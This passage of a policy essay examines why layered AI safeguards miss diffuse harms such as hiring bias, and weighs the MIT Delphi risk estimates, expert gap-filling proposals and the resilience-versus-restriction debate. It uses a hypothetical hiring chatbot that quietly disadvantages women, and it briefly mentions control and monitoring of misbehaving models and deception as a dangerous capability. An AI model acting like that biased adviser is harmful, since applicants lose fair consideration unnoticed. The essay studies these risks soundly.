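In five of the eight rows, the measures seemed better suited to weapons and attacks on infrastructure than to bias or damage to democracy. These were KYC checks, request and answer filters, drills, thresholds and prohibitions. Each needs something that slow or diffuse harms often lack. Identity checks need a misuser to keep out, filters need a description of the harmful content, thresholds need something to measure, and drills need an emergency that starts at a particular moment.

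Bug bounties are an exception because outsiders from many backgrounds may notice biases that a company's own staff overlook. But some experts thought bounties would work less well where people disagree about what counts as a flaw. The biology bounties at Anthropic and OpenAI don't pay for reports of bias, so they don't benefit from this possible strength.

Some measures outside the six families may cover more of the gap. Whistleblower protections drew fairly steady agreement across all four risks, and some experts considered them particularly useful against bias and misinformation. Access for outside researchers could let minority groups test models without paying much. Incident reporting may help less, since one expert thought it suited separate harmful events better than effects that build up gradually.

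### A biased adviser that passes every check

Suppose thousands of employers ask a chatbot which job applicants to interview. Among equally qualified people, it recommends 30% of the men and 27% of the women. Nobody designed it to favor men, and no employer asked it to.

Layered controls can miss bias in a model that employers use to assess job applicants. The employers are real companies, so they pass the identity check. Their requests are ordinary, and each answer is a polite assessment of someone's experience, so the filters don't block anything. The use policy may prohibit discrimination, but neither the employers nor the developer knows that it is happening. Nothing triggers the emergency plan, and the developer has set no threshold for bias.

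More filters of the same kind would not help, because the harm exists only in the pattern across many answers. If 50 men and 50 women applied for a job, the model would on average recommend 15 men and 13 or 14 women, but chance alone often changes such numbers by three or four. A tester would need about 3,500 applicants of each sex to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Yet if a million women applied, the model would recommend about 30,000 fewer of them than if it treated them like the men.

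The developer could find this bias by submitting thousands of applications twice, changing only the name. Uuk and colleagues report that an expert proposed similar bias tests, which would use measures fixed in advance and comply with discrimination law. But a test that changes only names could miss other biases, such as bias against people who took time off to raise children.

Damage to democracy can be even harder to test for. A tester can say that two identical applications should get the same answer, but there is no agreement on how much a chatbot should influence its users' political opinions.

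Bengio and colleagues see a similar limit in defence in depth, which they say mainly addresses accidents, malfunctions and malicious use. If a company replaces half its staff with a model that works perfectly, those people lose their jobs even though no layer has failed and no malicious user has got past one.

### Five risks that stayed above 10%

The MIT-led study *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* covered many of these wider effects. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The researchers recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and held three rounds between September and November 2025. All three rounds were completed by 214 of the experts.

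Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of people assessing each of the 24 risks ranged from 34 to 163. They divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, based on how likely they thought each level was by September 2030. Each point meant a 1% chance. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or the global collapse of democracy.

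They did this for two scenarios. In the first, organisations and governments continued as before and added no measures specific to AI. On average, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. In the second, organisations and governments made "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" to reduce the risks. Expected harm fell for every risk, but all 24 kept at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, and five stayed above 10%:

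- **Dangerous capabilities**, such as deception or skill in designing weapons: 12%, down from 21.5%
- **Weapons and cyberattacks:** 12%, down from 21%
- **Environmental harm:** 12%
- **Concentration of power:** 11%, down from 18%
- **Inequality and unemployment:** 11%

The four areas in the 2024 survey do not include environmental harm, concentration of power, or inequality and unemployment. Uuk and colleagues acknowledge that they did not invite specialists in some relevant fields, including labour markets. The survey's high ratings for audits and incident reports therefore provide little evidence about whether these measures would help with such risks.

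These three risks can also grow while every measure works as intended. For example, a data centre uses electricity whether or not the filter blocks a request. One expert in the Delphi study thought concentration of power was especially persistent because the companies that develop AI are often best placed to profit from it. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, suggests that such problems may need competition policy and worker protections as well as technical measures.

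### How far to trust the numbers

The exact percentages deserve little confidence, mostly for reasons the researchers themselves give. The participants specialised in AI risk, not forecasting, and earlier research found that such specialists often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do. Some volunteered for the study, and people worried about AI may be more likely to volunteer. Forecasting tournaments have produced estimates of only 0.01% to 0.35% by 2030, but for catastrophes that kill around 800 million people rather than one million.

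The definition of catastrophe also matters. The researchers raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion because some AI-related risks already cost more than $10 billion a year. Either a $100 billion loss or a million deaths counts as catastrophic, so experts may have had very different events in mind. Small changes to the definitions could also have moved some risks across the 10% line.

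Averages can hide disagreement, and the experts disagreed most about the chance of catastrophe. If eight experts say 5% and two say 40%, the average is 12%, although nobody gave a figure close to that.

The researchers left "pragmatic" efforts undefined because a specific budget might have influenced the answers. One expert may have imagined voluntary tests and another a strict licensing law. The 12% figures therefore do not estimate the risk that would remain with the six families of measures in place.

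It would also be a mistake to combine the 24 figures into a total. If every risk had a 5% chance and all were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 71%:

1 − 0.95²⁴ ≈ 0.71

If one shared cause produced all of them, it would be only 5%. The experts did not estimate how the risks were related.

The drop in risk between the two scenarios is somewhat more reliable than the figures for either one, because the same people judged both and a tendency to exaggerate would probably affect both. But the risks that started highest had the most room to drop, so a large drop does not prove that the measures work best against those risks.

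Decision-makers can still use these estimates. If the experts' 12% figure were ten times too high, the remaining 1.2% chance of losing $100 billion would still be an expected loss of $1.2 billion, which would justify spending a good deal on prevention.

### What experts proposed to fill the gaps

Several of the unrated proposals that experts sent to Uuk and colleagues would reach harms that the 27 listed measures handle poorly.

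One measure was to make companies pay for the damage their models do. Suppose the biased hiring adviser causes $20 million of harm a year and would cost $5 million a year to fix. If victims recover half their losses, the developer would owe $10 million a year, so fixing the bias is cheaper. If they recover only a tenth, it would owe $2 million and save money by leaving the bias in place.

Liability may work worst for hidden harms such as biased hiring, because a rejected applicant rarely learns how the model treated everyone else. Imagining the Digital Future Center's *Resilience requires clear limits, enforceable governance frameworks and meaningful avenues* argues that individuals cannot realistically detect bias in complex systems on their own, and that courts, regulators and ombudspersons need to help them challenge it. A regulator that can demand data from thousands of employers could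 prove bias that a single applicant could not.

On-site inspection would help with evidence that a company already has. Inspectors could read the results of bias tests that the company chose not to publish, or find that it never ran any. Experts also suggested placing regulators permanently inside companies and monitoring data centres for unauthorised training. These steps would reduce reliance on what a company reports about itself, but inspectors would not find evidence of a harm that nobody had recorded.

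For harms that are hard to define, experts proposed consulting the public before release, for example through citizen panels that discuss which uses are acceptable. A panel could help decide how much political persuasion by a chatbot is too much, which a developer must know before setting a threshold. Others wanted local risk assessments and the informed consent of affected communities. But consultation takes time, and a company can ignore the result unless the law requires it to respond.

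Monitoring after release could catch harms that appear only with many users. Several experts recommended A/B tests, in which a company gives two versions of a model to random groups and compares the results. Social media companies test their recommendation systems this way. An A/B test could reveal that a new version recommends fewer women for jobs than the old one, but it would miss a bias that both versions share. The developer would also need data from employers to find out who got the jobs.

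Some harms cross borders, so experts asked for international cooperation to close loopholes. The Delphi researchers make the same point about weapons, disinformation and competition between developers. A country that bans a dangerous capability is still at risk if its neighbour permits it, and its companies may lose business to the neighbour's companies. Governments can probably agree more easily on weapons, which nearly all of them fear, than on political speech.

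Many of these proposals give tasks to people or organisations other than the developer. That can strengthen defence in depth, but the Delphi researchers warn of an "accountability sink", where so many share responsibility that nobody acts. The experts in their study mostly held the developers of general-purpose AI and governments responsible, and considered users and the public the most vulnerable. Competition can weaken the controls of both developers and governments, because companies under pressure from rivals may also lobby for looser rules.

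### Resilience outside the developer

Another response is to accept that some harms will get past every measure on the model and to prepare society for them. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan make resilience their main answer to catastrophic risks. They define resilience as a system's capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it.

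The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* develops the argument with computer security as its main example. When worms began spreading across the internet, companies improved browsers and operating systems, tested software automatically, repaired flaws faster and paid outsiders to report them. Governments did not respond by restricting access to computers. Tools that find flaws far faster than any person have been free for years, and they have helped defenders a great deal, partly because defenders have better access to their own systems than attackers do.

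Kapoor and Narayanan concede that the change was painful and that, for a time, teenagers could bring down leading websites. They expect AI to cause similar trouble for schools, hospitals, power grids and small public agencies, and want governments to pay for AI-assisted security testing there. They also propose tracking dangerous materials and screening DNA orders more thoroughly to guard against biological attacks.

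Kapoor and Narayanan have also proposed four lines of defence, which the Hungarian news site Origo describes:

1. **Alignment:** developers try to give a model goals that do not conflict with people's interests.
2. **Control:** isolation, human oversight and live monitoring limit what a misbehaving model can do.
3. **Active defence:** organisations use AI to detect and stop attacks that involve AI.
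4. **Recovery:** operators prepare plans and backups to restore essential systems after a successful attack.

Developers supply most of the first two lines of defence, while most of the last two come from everyone else. According to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic ammette*, the pair criticise both some safety researchers' pessimism and some security specialists' view that AI brings nothing new.

The four lines mainly address attacks and loss of control, so they leave much of the same gap as the six families. A city can use a backup plan to restore its water supply, but the biased hiring adviser causes no breakdown that would prompt anyone to start recovering. Resilience against that kind of harm would look more like an easy way to appeal a rejection, or retraining for people who lose their jobs.

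RAND, a US research organisation, thinks a broader range of people and organisations can contribute, including individuals, firms, infrastructure operators, and local, state and national governments. It compares the task to civil defence and to preparations against terrorism after 2001.

### Whether resilience can replace limits on models

Kapoor and Narayanan argue that governments should rely on resilience instead of trying to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. Nuclear controls work partly because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent, and they think open-weight models and rival developers make new capabilities widely available within months. To prevent this, a government would have to license models, restrict open weights and perhaps control what researchers publish. A single discovery that made training cheaper could still make these controls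 ineffective.

Some experts worry about the measures' effect on liberty. The US government once restricted the export of encryption software because criminals might use it. Courts and officials later removed those restrictions, and online banking now depends on encryption.

Kapoor and Narayanan report an opposing view from the journalist Derek Thompson, who argues that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its makers did not expect, and that this can justify stopping companies from selling dangerous products. Resilience is harder to build against a danger nobody has foreseen, although general preparations such as backups and spare hospital capacity would still help. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that Thompson never specifies which restrictions he wants.

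AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes that control alone, without alignment, can keep advanced AI safe. If that criticism is right, outside defences would be a poor substitute for work on the model itself.

The Delphi researchers object that users and the companies that build products on a model would often act too late, or on too small a scale, to prevent the most severe harms. One measure on a general-purpose model can reduce several risks at once, while thousands of hospitals each have to protect themselves. The researchers want other organisations to add layers of protection without replacing the duties of developers and governments. *Resilience and Adaptation to Advanced AI* supports adding these layers because measures on models can fail and some developers release models without any.

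The case for relying on resilience is fairly strong in cybersecurity, where defenders can repair flaws and restore data. It is weaker for an engineered pandemic, because deaths that occur before a recovery plan takes effect cannot be reversed.

Restrictions on AI models and resilience measures can also make each other more useful. Suppose 1,000 hospitals have a serious software flaw and 50 of them repair it each month. Without restrictions on a new model, attackers could reach all 1,000 on the first day. If restrictions keep attackers from exploiting the flaw for four months, 200 hospitals will be safe by then and 800 will still be exposed. If the government also pays for help that doubles the pace of repairs, 400 will be safe by then.

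Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restricting access may help in the short run, so part of the practical disagreement is whether governments would use the extra time. They are not very hopeful that the United States would, because resilience needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies. A president can restrict a few companies by order, and Kapoor and Narayanan suspect this is one reason restrictions appeal to policymakers, even where repairing hospital software would protect more people.
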